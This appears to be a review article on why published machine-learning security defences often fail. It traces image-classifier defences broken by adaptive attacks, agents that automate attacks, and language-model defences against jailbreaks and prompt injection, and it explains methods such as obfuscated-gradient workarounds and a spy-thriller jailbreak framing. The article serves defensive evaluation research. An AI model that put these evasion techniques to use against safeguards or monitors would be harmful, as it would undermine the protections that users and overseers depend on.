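# Limits of Empirical Security Research on Machine Learning: Narrow Datasets, Missing Models and Author Responses, and the Cycle of Attack and Defence

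## What a security claim about a learning system says, and how it is tested

Machine learning systems get their behaviour from data rather than from hand-written rules. To build a program that tells stop signs from speed-limit signs, an engineer collects labelled photographs, and a training procedure adjusts the program's numerical settings, called weights, until it labels most of the photographs correctly. The trained program, called a model, can then sort new photographs. Other models flag malicious software, and large language models write text in reply to requests. Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit models' dependence on data, and of ways to stop them. In its catalogue of attacks and terms, the US standards institute NIST (2025) counted more than 11,000 references on the subject posted online between 2021 and July 2024.

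Most of the field's evidence comes from experiments. The learning algorithms in common use lack the kind of security proofs that cryptographers sometimes have, so engineers mostly adopt protections because they appear to work. Someone proposes a defence (a method intended to make a model withstand deliberate attack), runs some attacks against it and publishes the score. The score's strength as evidence depends on exactly what the defender claimed and how hard anyone tried to disprove it.

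### Five kinds of attack

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. A person can usually still recognise the altered input. NIST describes a demonstration in which researchers defeated a road sign recognition system by putting black and white stickers on the signs.

An attacker plants a backdoor earlier, while the model is being trained. It is hidden behaviour that the attacker later sets off with a trigger in the input. The attacker might add a small square of white pixels to a few training photographs and change their labels. The finished model then gives photographs with the white square the label the attacker chose, but works normally on others, which helps keep the backdoor from being noticed. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, stress that the attacker needs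 both good performance on ordinary inputs and control over the triggered ones.

Membership inference is a privacy attack in which the attacker tries to tell whether a particular record was in the training data. For example, if a hospital trains a model only on patients with a certain disease, anyone who finds out that a neighbour's record was in that data learns the neighbour's diagnosis.

The remaining two attacks concern language models. In a jailbreak, the user gets around restrictions that the developer placed on the model's output. One that Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, report presents a request for instructions on making dangerous materials as research for a spy thriller. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in material that the model will read on the user's behalf. An assistant built into an email program might open a message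 containing an order to forward certain emails to the attacker, and carry it out. The weakness exists because a language model receives its instructions and its data through the same channel, as text. (NIST's glossary also counts users who override an application's instructions themselves; Nasr and colleagues keep the term for the outsider, and the narrower sense is the more useful one here.)

### Threat models, access and Kerckhoffs' principle

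No system can withstand an attacker who can rewrite the model's weights or replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. A defender therefore has to state which attacks the system is meant to withstand, and this statement is called the threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a widely used guide to testing defences, divides the threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It argues that without a threat model, a security claim is either impossible or trivial to refute.

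Attackers have different goals. Some will accept any wrong label (an untargeted attack), while others need a specific one (a targeted attack). In malware detection, the attacker wants only one kind of error, in which a malicious program is classified as harmless.

Research on images has mostly settled on defining the attacker's capabilities by how much each pixel may change. Image files usually store colour values from 0 to 255, and a common rule lets the attacker change every value by at most 8. Researchers write this as an $L_\infty$ limit of $\epsilon = 8/255$. The rule is precise, but few real attackers would be limited in this way. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and wants to evade an automatic copyright filter. That person can crop the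 picture or re-film a television screen, because the viewers won't mind. Carlini and colleagues concede that the pixel rule is a poor match for real threats, but defend it by arguing that a model which fails under tiny changes will almost certainly fail against freer attackers too. This argument seems right as a reason to reject defences that fail under the pixel rule, but it gives no reason to trust one that passes.

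The threat model also determines what counts as a break, which is a later demonstration that a published defence fails under the conditions in which it was supposed to hold. If the defenders claimed robustness only to changes up to a certain size, an attack that uses a larger change may be informative, but it is not a break.

An attacker's knowledge depends on their access to the model. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights and design and can compute anything from them. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit inputs and look at outputs, which may include the model's confidence scores or just its final answer. Grey-box access covers everything in between. A defence that holds against white-box attackers also holds against black-box attackers under the same limits, because black-box attackers can do strictly less, but the reverse does not follow.

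The standard view among security researchers is that a defender should assume the attacker knows how the system works. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist, argued in an article on military ciphers that a cipher should remain secure even when the enemy knows how it works, as long as the key stays secret. Kerckhoffs' principle now applies to systems in general, which should stay secure when their design is known.

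The principle allows some secrets. Carlini and colleagues ask that a secret be easy to replace if it leaks, and that an attacker be unable to work it out by querying the system. Fresh random numbers for every input meet both conditions, but a single fixed vector of random numbers added to every output fails the second, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) says that a compelling threat model should at least let attackers who lack the weights know the model's architecture and training algorithm and send queries.

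An adaptive attack is built with knowledge of the particular defence it is meant to defeat, and it can be much more effective than a standard attack. The usual attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient. They compute how the model's error responds to a small change in each pixel, change all the pixels in the direction that increases the error, and repeat. Some defences happen to make the gradient useless, for instance by rounding off the input. The standard attack then fails, although the changes that would fool the model still exist. An attacker who understands this can find them by estimating the gradient from queries or by following a different error function.

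The result of a security test depends heavily on whether the attacker or the defender moves first. Gilmer and colleagues point out that any attack procedure that ignores the defender's model is effectively a fixed source of inputs, which a defender can sample and train on. The same is true of a static test set, a collection of old attack inputs that researchers reuse unchanged on new defences. A defence can easily score well against attacks that were chosen before it was built. In deployment, the attacker moves second and studies the finished defence.

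Tests should also give the attacker a generous computing budget. Nasr and colleagues argue that if a cluster of graphics processors can break a defence in 24 hours, nobody should regard it as secure in the way a cipher is. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* argues that merely slowing an attack from one second to ten adds no robustness.

### Why one attack is enough

A claim that a defence works covers every attack the threat model permits, so one successful attack within that model is enough to refute it. Supporting the claim therefore takes very different evidence from refuting it.

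The asymmetry holds across computer security. In *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, Herley (2016) argues that people can observe that a system is insecure, because they can see it fail, but no observation shows that it is secure. A system can go years without incident and still have a flaw that nobody has found or exploited. Herley, for example, had kept a six-letter lowercase password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without trouble. A single successful attack can, however, refute a claim that a protection is sufficient.

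For classifiers, this can be made exact. Clean accuracy is a model's accuracy on ordinary inputs that nobody has tampered with, and a few hundred or a few thousand random samples give a good estimate of it. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under the worst change the threat model allows:

$$\text{RA}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{d\in\Delta}\mathbf{1}[f(x+d)=y]\Big]$$

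Here $x$ is an input, $y$ is its correct label, and $f(x+d)$ is the label the model assigns after the attacker adds the change $d$. The set $\Delta$ contains all permitted changes, including no change. $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 when it is false, so the minimum is 1 only if the model assigns the correct label under every permitted change. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over inputs.

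Nobody can compute that minimum by trying every permitted change. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, the size used in the popular CIFAR-10 dataset, has 3,072 colour values. If each can move by up to 8 steps either way, there are up to $17^{3072}$ permitted changes, a number with more than 3,700 digits. Cleverer methods do not remove the difficulty in general, because the exact computation is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, as Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench*, a public ranking of defended image classifiers. Random sampling doesn't help much either, because failures may be very rare. If a system fails on one random input in a billion, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker who searches deliberately may still find one.

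So researchers run an attack instead. An attack is a procedure that picks one permitted change $a(x)$ for each input. The minimum over a set can never exceed the value at any one member of the set, which gives

$$\min_{d\in\Delta}\mathbf{1}[f(x+d)=y]\;\le\;\mathbf{1}[f(x+a(x))=y].$$

The inequality still holds when we average both sides over the test inputs, so the accuracy measured under any particular attack is an upper bound on the robust accuracy for those inputs. The true robust accuracy may equal this bound or be far lower. Only a mathematical proof can give a lower bound.

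For example, a defended model might classify 1,000 images correctly before any attack. If a first attack makes it misclassify 100 of them, the defence appears to have a robust accuracy of 90%. If a second attack succeeds on 700, the figure drops to 30%. If 20 of the first attack's 100 images are ones the second missed, the two attacks together succeed on 720, and the figure is 28%. The defence is the same throughout, and a third attack might lower the figure further but cannot raise it.

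The right way to combine attacks is to score each image against all of them and count it as robust only if it survives every one, as Carlini and colleagues recommend. Averaging the two results would give 60%, which doesn't reflect any realistic threat. Quoting the stronger attack alone would give 30%, but could miss images that only the other attack breaks. The RobustBench ranking uses the recommended method with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that run in sequence, each only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break.

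A bound of this kind can be fairly tight. One early leader of the ranking scored 66.58% under AutoAttack, and a further attack lowered that only to 66.56%. However, *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026), which uses the same set of attacks, still describes its measured robust accuracy as an upper bound, because stronger attacks may exist that nobody has discovered. Stronger attacks also usually take more computing time, as *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) points out, so an evaluation that uses little computing time tends to overstate the defence's robustness.

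Failed attacks are some evidence that a defence works, in proportion to how strong they were and how well they fitted the defence. They can also fail for reasons such as a mistake in the attack code. Carlini and colleagues suggest some simple checks. With no limit on the size of the change, every attack should eventually succeed on every image. Once the limit is large enough to turn any picture plain grey, no model can do better than guessing, so a higher reported accuracy means that the attack is not working. These checks catch broken attacks, but they can't show that a working attack is the best one available.

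Robust accuracy should also be reported with attack success rate and clean accuracy. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Backdoor researchers measure it on inputs that carry the trigger. For altered images, it is useful to count only those that the model classified correctly before they were altered. Suppose two models both have a robust accuracy of 60%, but the first has a clean accuracy of 90% and the second 70%. Attacks spoiled 30 of every 90 correct answers in the first model, a success rate of 33%, and 10 of every 70 in the second, or 14%. For this reason, *RobustBlack* (2024), a study of black-box attacks, compares models by attack success rate. Clean accuracy is needed too, because a classifier that labels every input "cat" is useless even though no attack can change its output.

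### What it means to repeat a result

The second attack in the example requires a working copy of the defence. The code, data and trained model behind a paper's results are called its artifacts, and Carlini and colleagues urge defenders to release both the code and the exact model they tested. Without these, other researchers have to rebuild the defence from its written description, which is slow. Carlini and colleagues report that researchers who re-examined a group of defences from a 2018 conference spent five times as long re-implementing them as testing their security.

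Some conferences now run artifact evaluation, in which a committee checks submitted artifacts. USENIX Security, a leading security conference, awards separate badges for artifacts that are available, that run, and that reproduce the paper's results.

*Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility* (Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, 2023) uses the US National Academies' definitions of three terms that are easy to confuse. A result is reproducible if an independent team gets it again from the same code and data, replicable if new data or different methods lead to the same finding, and generalisable if the finding also holds in other settings.

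Suppose the defenders in the example ran only the first attack and reported 90%. A stranger who downloads their code and model, reruns that attack and gets 90% has reproduced the result. Another team that writes its own version of the defence, collects a thousand fresh photographs and again finds about 90% has replicated it. Further teams might get similar figures on other kinds of images and other model designs. If everyone uses only the first attack, all these results can agree while the true robust accuracy on the original images is 28% or lower. Reproduction confirms that the measurement happened as described, but Olszewski and colleagues note that it also carries over any errors in the original code. For a security claim, an artifact is more valuable for letting outsiders try something the authors didn't than for letting them repeat the original measurement.

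A published score can therefore be unreliable for several reasons. A new attack may defeat the defence, as has happened to many others. The test images may come from one narrow dataset that doesn't resemble the images the system will process in use. The code or trained model may be missing, so other researchers cannot test the new attack on the original defence. When researchers ask the authors about a discrepancy, the reply may resolve it but never be published.

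## How defences for image classifiers were published and then broken

By early 2025, researchers had shown that more than thirty peer-reviewed defences against adversarial examples were ineffective (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *AutoAdvExBench*). Usually, a team proposes a method, tests it against existing attacks, reports high robust accuracy and gets the paper accepted at a good conference. Someone else then reads the code, works out why the old attacks failed and writes one that succeeds. The original team patches the method or drops it, and a year or two later another team may try something similar.

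### Defensive distillation, 2016

In May 2016 Nicolas Papernot and colleagues presented defensive distillation at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference. Engineers already used distillation to transfer what a large network had learned to a smaller one. The defence adapts this idea, as described in the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018). The defender trains a network and records the probabilities it gives for each training image, for example 90% "seven" and 8% "one", then trains the network again with those probabilities in place of the plain labels. Against the attacks of the time, the defence reduced the attack success rate from 95% to 0.5%.

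In July 2016, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that the defence also resisted the fast gradient sign method, a simple attack that takes a single step along the gradient. The same month, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) showed that a slightly modified standard attack broke the defence.

The trick depends on the last step of a classifier. The network computes a score $z_i$ for each class, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

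$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Distillation makes the scores much larger. If the score of the correct class exceeds all the others by 200, each wrong class has a probability of about $e^{-200}$, or $10^{-87}$, and the gradient of that probability is about as small. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds such a number to zero, so an attack that follows the gradient has no direction to move in. Dividing all the scores by the same constant makes the gradient usable again. The order of the scores doesn't change, so the network's answer stays the same.

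Carlini and Wagner shrank the scores and made two other minor changes to the attack. On a dataset of handwritten digits, they got the network to output a wrong digit of their choice for 96.4% of images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. This was about two months after the defence was presented at a conference. In August, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) added three new attacks that always succeeded, with or without distillation. According to the 2018 survey, Papernot and colleagues later published an extended version of the defence that dealt with the numerical problems.

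### Ten detectors, 2017

Because it was proving hard to classify altered images correctly, several teams tried to detect them instead. A detector only has to flag an input as suspicious, and the system can then refuse to classify it. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (May 2017), Carlini and Wagner tested ten detection methods from seven papers of the previous year. Many missed altered images even when the attacker knew nothing about the detector, and all ten failed against attacks designed to evade them.

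An attack on a plain classifier increases only the classifier's error. To evade a detector as well, the attacker chooses an error function that also rewards images that the detector classifies as normal. The detectors' designers had measured properties that seemed intrinsic to adversarial examples, but Carlini and Wagner showed that these properties were not.

A detector from 2019 compared a network's scores for an image with its scores for noisy copies of that image, and its designers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, noticed that the standard attacks produce two kinds of unusual image. Some lie so close to the border between two classes that noise changes the predicted class, and in others the network is abnormally confident. They therefore altered the input until its scores matched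 those of an ordinary image from a different class. Once they had also averaged over the noise, the attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught none of the altered images.

### Obfuscated gradients, 2018

The next group of defences came from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine learning conferences. In February 2018, almost three months before the conference met, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner released *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They examined the nine accepted papers that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof and found that seven relied on what they named obfuscated gradients. Their attacks broke six of the seven defences completely and one partially, each under the threat model in its own paper. One of the seven was a statistic for detecting altered images, which its designers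 said they had not meant as a defence. The two defences that held up both used adversarial training, training the model on adversarial examples.

A defence obfuscates gradients when its design makes the gradient useless to an attacker. Suppose, for example, that a classifier looks at a single pixel. The defence rounds the pixel's value $x$ to the nearest multiple of 10, which gives $g(x)$. The classifier then computes $s(x)=g(x)-97$ and answers "cat" if $s(x)$ is negative and "dog" if it is positive. In a picture of a cat, the pixel's value is 93, so $g(x)=90$, $s(x)=-7$ and the answer is correct. Under the threat model, the attacker can change the pixel's value by up to 8.

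A gradient attack computes how $s$ responds to a tiny change in $x$:

$$\frac{ds}{dx}=\frac{ds}{dg}\cdot\frac{dg}{dx}=1\cdot 0=0$$

The second factor is zero because 93.1 rounds to 90, just as 93 does. With a slope of zero, the attack never changes the picture, and the defender counts it as robust. But 95, only 2 away from 93, rounds to 100, which gives $s=3$ and the answer "dog", so an adversarial example existed that the attack did not find.

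To get around the rounding, the attacker runs the defended classifier as it is, but computes the slope as if rounding returned its input unchanged. That replaces the 0 in the equation with a 1. The attack now raises the pixel to 94, which still gives "cat", and then to 95, which gives "dog". The substitution works because rounding never moves a value far. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner called this technique Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. An attacker could try all 17 permitted values for one pixel, but a photograph has thousands of pixels, so the attacker needs the slope.

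One of the nine papers proposed almost exactly this defence, reducing the number of colour levels in an image, along with JPEG compression and three other transformations. The paper reported over 60% accuracy under attack for the strongest versions. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner cut the accuracy of the strongest to 0%.

Randomness can also make gradients unreliable. Another of the defences resized and padded each image at random before classifying it, so a gradient computed for one random draw was a poor guide to the next. Its designers wrote that an attack over many more draws would be "computationally impossible", but averaging the gradient over random draws cut accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0%. A third group of defences ran the image through a long chain of repeated computations, which made the gradient shrink to nothing or grow without limit. In one of these, PixelDefend, the attackers replaced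 the part that caused this with a simple approximation, as in the rounding example, and cut accuracy from a claimed 46% to 9%.

An evaluator can often detect obfuscated gradients, even without knowing how to get around them, by comparing the results of different attacks. An attack that takes many small steps should succeed more often than one that takes a single step, and white-box attacks should succeed more often than black-box attacks. Allowing larger changes to the image should raise the success rate, and trying 100,000 random changes should not find an adversarial example that a gradient attack missed. If any of these expectations fails, the gradient attack has probably stalled. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner caution that these signs may not cover every case.

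Sometimes the defenders' own results already suggested that their attack was too weak. Thermometer encoding turned each colour value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became 1111110000. Combined with adversarial training, it kept a reported 80% accuracy under its designers' white-box attack. Yet images altered to fool a different model reduced accuracy to 67%, so an attack made without access to the defended model had beaten one with full access. A better white-box attack reduced accuracy to 30%. Adversarial training alone kept about 50%, so the encoding had made the model easier to attack.

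### Thirteen defences with better tests, 2020

Defenders responded to these results by testing their own defences with adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that almost no defence papers included an adaptive attack in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by early 2020. To find out whether this had helped, they selected thirteen defences from ICLR and two other major machine learning conferences, ICML and NeurIPS. Most came with adaptive attacks by their own designers. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen, and the designers of twelve confirmed the results. Tramèr and colleagues released their findings in February 2020, before five of the thirteen defences had been presented at ICLR that spring.

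Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, not at random, and left out any that they expected to fail for the same reason as one already chosen. But they chose before attacking any of them and reported every case, so the selection probably didn't favour weak defences by much.

The most mundane failure was that of ensemble diversity, a defence that trains several networks together and rewards them for spreading their probabilities differently over the wrong classes, in the hope that one altered image won't fool them all. Its designers reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1, could change by 0.01. They had run many attacks, but three of these were nearly identical and took only ten steps each. Tramèr and colleagues broke the defence without needing any insight into how it worked. They started from the designers'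 own code and trained model, and tripling the step size cut accuracy to 26%. Increasing the number of steps to 50 reduced it to 20%, and 250 steps reduced it to 10%, after which more steps made no difference. Starting three times from different random points brought it to 7%. They then switched to an attack that starts from a heavily altered image the model already gets wrong and moves back towards the original. This cut accuracy to 5%, and repeating it a few times cut it to 0%.

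In *k*-winners-take-all, by contrast, the designers disabled the gradient on purpose. Each layer of the network keeps only its *k* largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. A minute change to the image can alter which outputs survive, so the model's error stays flat over tiny regions and jumps between them. The gradient at any point describes only the flat patch around it. The designers assumed that an attacker without a gradient would have to use altered images made for another model, which worked poorly. Tramèr and colleagues instead estimated the overall slope by averaging over 20,000 random points near the image. Their attack reduced the accuracy of the version with adversarial training from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16%.

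The table lists these two results and four others, all on CIFAR-10. ME-Net discards random pixels and reconstructs the image, and mixup inference blends each image with others before classifying it. The last defence listed uses one adversarially trained detector per class and picks the class whose detector scores highest.

| Defence | Permitted change (scale 0 to 1) | Robust accuracy reported | Robust accuracy re-measured |
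|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble diversity (2019) | 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% |
| *k*-winners-take-all, with adversarial training (2020) | 0.031 | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes (2019) | 0.031 | 57% | under 5% |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training (2019) | 0.031 | about 50% | 32% |
| Mixup inference (2020) | 0.031 | about 57% | 43.9% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training, detectors only (2020) | 0.031 | 55% | 37% |

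The lower half of the table shows that breaking a defence does not always reduce robust accuracy to zero, but the remaining accuracy may come from another part of the system. The network underneath mixup inference had a robust accuracy of 42.5% on its own, so mixup inference added almost nothing. ME-Net's remaining 32% was lower than the 40% or more that adversarial training alone achieves on the same type of network. ME-Net's training had used an attack too weak to find the worst changes, so the model never learned to resist them.

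Most of the designers had attacked their own defences, but their attacks missed a lot, often because they had reused an adaptive attack written for an earlier defence without redesigning it. Sometimes the attack had the wrong objective. Tramèr and colleagues wrote that the team behind the detectors in the table's last row "seemed to have done everything right", but that team's attack tried to raise the highest score among the wrong classes. Suppose the correct class scores 5 and the best wrong class scores 3. An attack that adds 10 to both raises its objective by 10 but leaves the answer unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues instead raised one wrong class's score relative to the others, and repeated this for each wrong class in turn.

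Other evaluations contained numerical faults or coding errors. The error-correcting-codes defence combined several networks and passed their outputs through functions that largely cancelled each other out mathematically but made the computed gradient unstable. Its designers reported nearly 40% accuracy when every colour value could move by 0.5, which is enough to turn any picture plain grey. Accuracy generally fell as the changes grew, and they took this as evidence that the gradient was sound. Another defence rejected images that were too hard to turn into adversarial examples. Its code for the standard attack lacked a step that keeps each move the same size. The defence itself used the same code, so the error also weakened its detector.

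Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques for these attacks, which were consistently simpler than the ones the designers had tried. The 2020 results are in one respect more troubling than those of 2018, because the designers could have found the same weaknesses with published tools, and most had set out to look for them.

### What AutoAttack and RobustBench fixed

Software can prevent many of these mistakes. In 2020 Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released AutoAttack, which automatically chooses the number of steps, the step size and the error function, any of which an evaluator can get wrong by hand. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), which uses AutoAttack to measure robustness, attributes its popularity to fixed settings, automatic checks that the attack has run long enough, and the variety of its four parts.

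Two of the four parts follow the gradient. The first increases the classifier's usual training error. The second aims at particular wrong classes and uses a ratio of differences between class scores. Multiplying every score by a constant doesn't change this ratio, so the second part avoids the weakness in earlier attacks that made defensive distillation appear to work. The third part looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, changes square patches at random and keeps the changes that help. It uses no gradient, so it can still succeed when a defence has made the gradient useless.

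Croce and Hein ran the suite on more than fifty defended models. In all but one case they found a lower robust accuracy than the published figure, often by more than ten percentage points, according to *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of how researchers test robustness. The RobustBench ranking then applied the same suite to every entry, which made scores from different papers comparable for the first time. As of September 2026, *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes RobustBench as the reference benchmark for adversarial robustness and AutoAttack as its standard tool.

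AutoAttack computes new changes to the images for each model, so it is a much better test than a static test set. But its procedure is fixed and public. Tramèr and colleagues state as an informal theorem that, for any attack, someone can build a defence that stops it but is still not robust. The 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues explains why this can happen without bad intent. Researchers developed existing attacks and their default settings on existing defences, so there is a good chance that the same attacks and settings will work badly on a new one.

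AutoAttack's developers had tested it on four of the same thirteen defences, and on two of them it only partly succeeded where hand-written attacks broke the defence completely. It also doesn't work directly on detectors, because an attacker has to evade the detector as well as fool the classifier. A RobustBench score is therefore most informative for a plain classifier with nothing random or unusual in front of it, and is a preliminary check for other designs.

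A suite of attacks can also adapt to some extent. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) presented a program that searches for the best combination of reusable components, taken from earlier adaptive attacks, to use against each defence. On ten of the 24 defences tested, it found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, and on the others it did about as well or better. The program could only combine techniques already in its library.

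A ranking also depends on its threat model. Talluri describes a later benchmark that tested 16 models with nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. When the attacker could pick the most damaging attack for each model, accuracy was below random guessing, even where the average over attacks had improved. Talluri also reports that defences which use an image generator to clean up the input, a popular approach in recent years, failed once attackers computed the gradient through the generator correctly and sampled its randomness properly. The ICLR 2018 defences failed in the same way, though they used older models that needed less compute.

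Simple errors also got into published defences. The defence Sabre was in the programme of the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, where defensive distillation had appeared eight years earlier. A paper by Carlini from the same year, listed in gwern.net's *'adversarial examples' directory*, is subtitled "Fixing 1 Line of Code Breaks Sabre".

### Agents that write the attack

Carlini co-wrote most of the breaks described so far. A few specialists can't attack every new defence, and they have little reason to attack most. Carlini, Rando and colleagues observe that academics don't usually count breaking a single defence as a research contribution. Attackers therefore break eight, ten or thirteen defences in one paper and build the paper around some new kind of failure. A defence that doesn't fit such a paper may go untested for years, and its survival is then weak evidence of its strength.

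Language models can now do some of the work of breaking image defences. Nasr and colleagues point out that the best way to attack such a defence has long been for a person to write and run code. An AI agent, a language model that can read files, run programs and revise its work based on the results, can try to do this instead. AutoAdvExBench measures how often agents succeed.

To build the benchmark, Carlini, Rando and colleagues searched more than 600,000 papers and picked out 211 distinct defences with public code. They got the code of only 46 papers to run, which gave 51 implementations. They added 24 versions of published defences that a self-study course had rewritten to be easy to analyse. The agent receives the defence's code, 1,000 images and a limit on how much it may change each image. It succeeds if the altered images reduce the defence's accuracy to less than half of its accuracy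 on the unaltered images. Scoring is automatic and leaves little room for dispute, because it only checks whether the altered images fool the model.

General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences in the first trials. The researchers then built a special agent that worked in four stages, as a human attacker would. In the March 2025 results, the agent, using Anthropic's model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got 31 of the 51 real implementations to accept images and return probabilities in a usable form. It obtained a usable gradient for 22, a working one-step attack for 13 and a full attack for 11. None of the models tested could attack any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow software library, because they kept calling functions that the old version did not have. Obfuscated gradients, which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had named seven years earlier, still separated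 novices from experts. In one case the agent replaced a rounding-like step with an invented gradient, the sum of the input pixels, which gave no useful direction for the attack. When a gradient existed but led in the wrong direction, the agent never found the remedy.

Models quickly got better at breaking the real defences. The conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), published that July, includes the newer Claude Opus 4, which broke 30% of them, against 13% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two models scored almost the same on the course exercises (79% and 75%). Several agents combined broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of the exercises. Success on tidy teaching code is therefore a rather poor predictor of success on research code.

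Other researchers had already published attacks on some of the defences, so a model may have read about those attacks during training. This seems to have mattered little in the first round, since giving the agent the attack paper did not noticeably help. The benchmark's creators warn that a successful attack does not prove that a method fails, because they may have run some defences in simplified form or with poor settings. The percentages also come from mid-2025 models, and current ones would probably do better.

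Agents have since also produced new attacks. In *Claudini* (2026), researchers had agents repeatedly revise a library of more than thirty attacks on language models, which led to algorithms that outperformed all of them. The researchers argue that defences should, at a minimum, be tested with this kind of automated search.

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues wrote that no automated tool, however sophisticated, could fully evaluate a defence. They had in mind programs like AutoAttack, which run the same procedure on every defence. An agent that reads the code and guesses where the weak point is roughly does what they recommended, so their argument applies less strongly to it. But they were also right that a failed attack doesn't prove a defence is robust. When an agent fails to break a defence, the measured accuracy is still only an upper bound on its accuracy against the strongest possible attack.

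Even imperfect agents could allow defences to be broken before publication rather than months after it. In the March 2025 tests, an attempt on one defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74 in model fees. At that price, a defence's designers can run the attack before they submit a paper, and reviewers can run it before they accept one, which could keep weak defences out of the literature. This only works for defences whose code runs. Of the 211 defences in the original collection, 165 did not run after a few hours of effort, so a person or agent would have to repair their code first.

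## Language-model defences tested against old attacks

Attacks on image classifiers are fairly easy to automate, and to score by checking whether the label has changed. Attacks on language models are harder to automate and score, so researchers have mostly tested their defences for these models on attacks that other people had already written.

### Why text is harder to attack by machine

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter but can only swap a token for a different one, and small changes in wording can have large, unpredictable effects. The gradient is therefore a poor guide to which swaps will work. GCG, the best-known gradient attack on language models, takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries in total, to find a string of 20 tokens. Even so, Nasr and colleagues consider attacks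 of this type unreliable.

Skilled people regularly break language-model defences that automated attacks have failed to break. Nobody can design an adversarial image by eye, but anyone who writes well can try to persuade a language model to do something its defences are meant to prevent. Human attackers are expensive, though, and their skill varies a lot.

Success is also harder to define. Whether a reply really helps a criminal is a matter of degree, so researchers usually use another language model as a judge, and an attack may then fool the judge rather than the target. In one experiment by Nasr and colleagues, the automated attacker learned to raise its score in a way that revealed nothing about the defence, and the researchers ended up verifying all their attacks by hand. In *SecOPD*, Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026) found that a benchmark's official test of success, which looks for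 a particular string in the reply, was too unreliable to use alone. They added two judge models, ran each three times, and counted an attack as successful only if all six answers were yes. This strict rule probably misses some real successes, which makes a defence look a little better than it is.

Prompt injection is easier to score when the attacker wants a specific action, because a program can check whether the assistant sent the email.

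### What a fixed list of attacks measures

A ready-made test set avoids most of this trouble. AgentDojo, a popular benchmark from 2024, simulates an assistant that handles email, banking and travel, and contains 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security cases. HarmBench is a similar benchmark for jailbreaks. People who propose defences usually run a static test set like these, a general-purpose automated attack with a small computing budget, or both, according to Nasr and colleagues, who call this strictly worse than the practice in adversarial machine learning a decade ago.

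If a defence stops all 629 attacks in a test, its designers can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.5% of future attacks will succeed, but only if the 629 are a random sample of the attacks it will face. Researchers commonly insert the same template, with the same phrasing, into every case, so the cases cover the assistant's tasks quite well but include very few of the possible attacks. A filter that has learned to recognise the template will stop all 629 and still leave the model more or less undefended against an attacker who phrases things differently.

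Designers don't have to cheat for this to happen. Many train their defence on known attacks and hope it will generalise to new ones. That hope is reasonable in most of machine learning, because tomorrow's photographs of cats will look much like today's. But attackers try to write something the defence has not seen.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, re-tested twelve defences in a study released in October 2025 and published at USENIX Security 2026. The reported attack success rates had been near zero for most of the defences. Adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of the twelve.

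The defences fall into four kinds. Prompting defences add text that draws the model's attention to the user's task. Two of these, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, let through as few as 1% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks but more than 95% of adaptive ones, and a third, RPO, failed against 98% of adaptive jailbreaks. Defences of a second kind train the model on examples of attacks. Adaptive attacks raised the success rate against Meta-SecAlign from a reported 2% to 96%, and they succeeded every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ.

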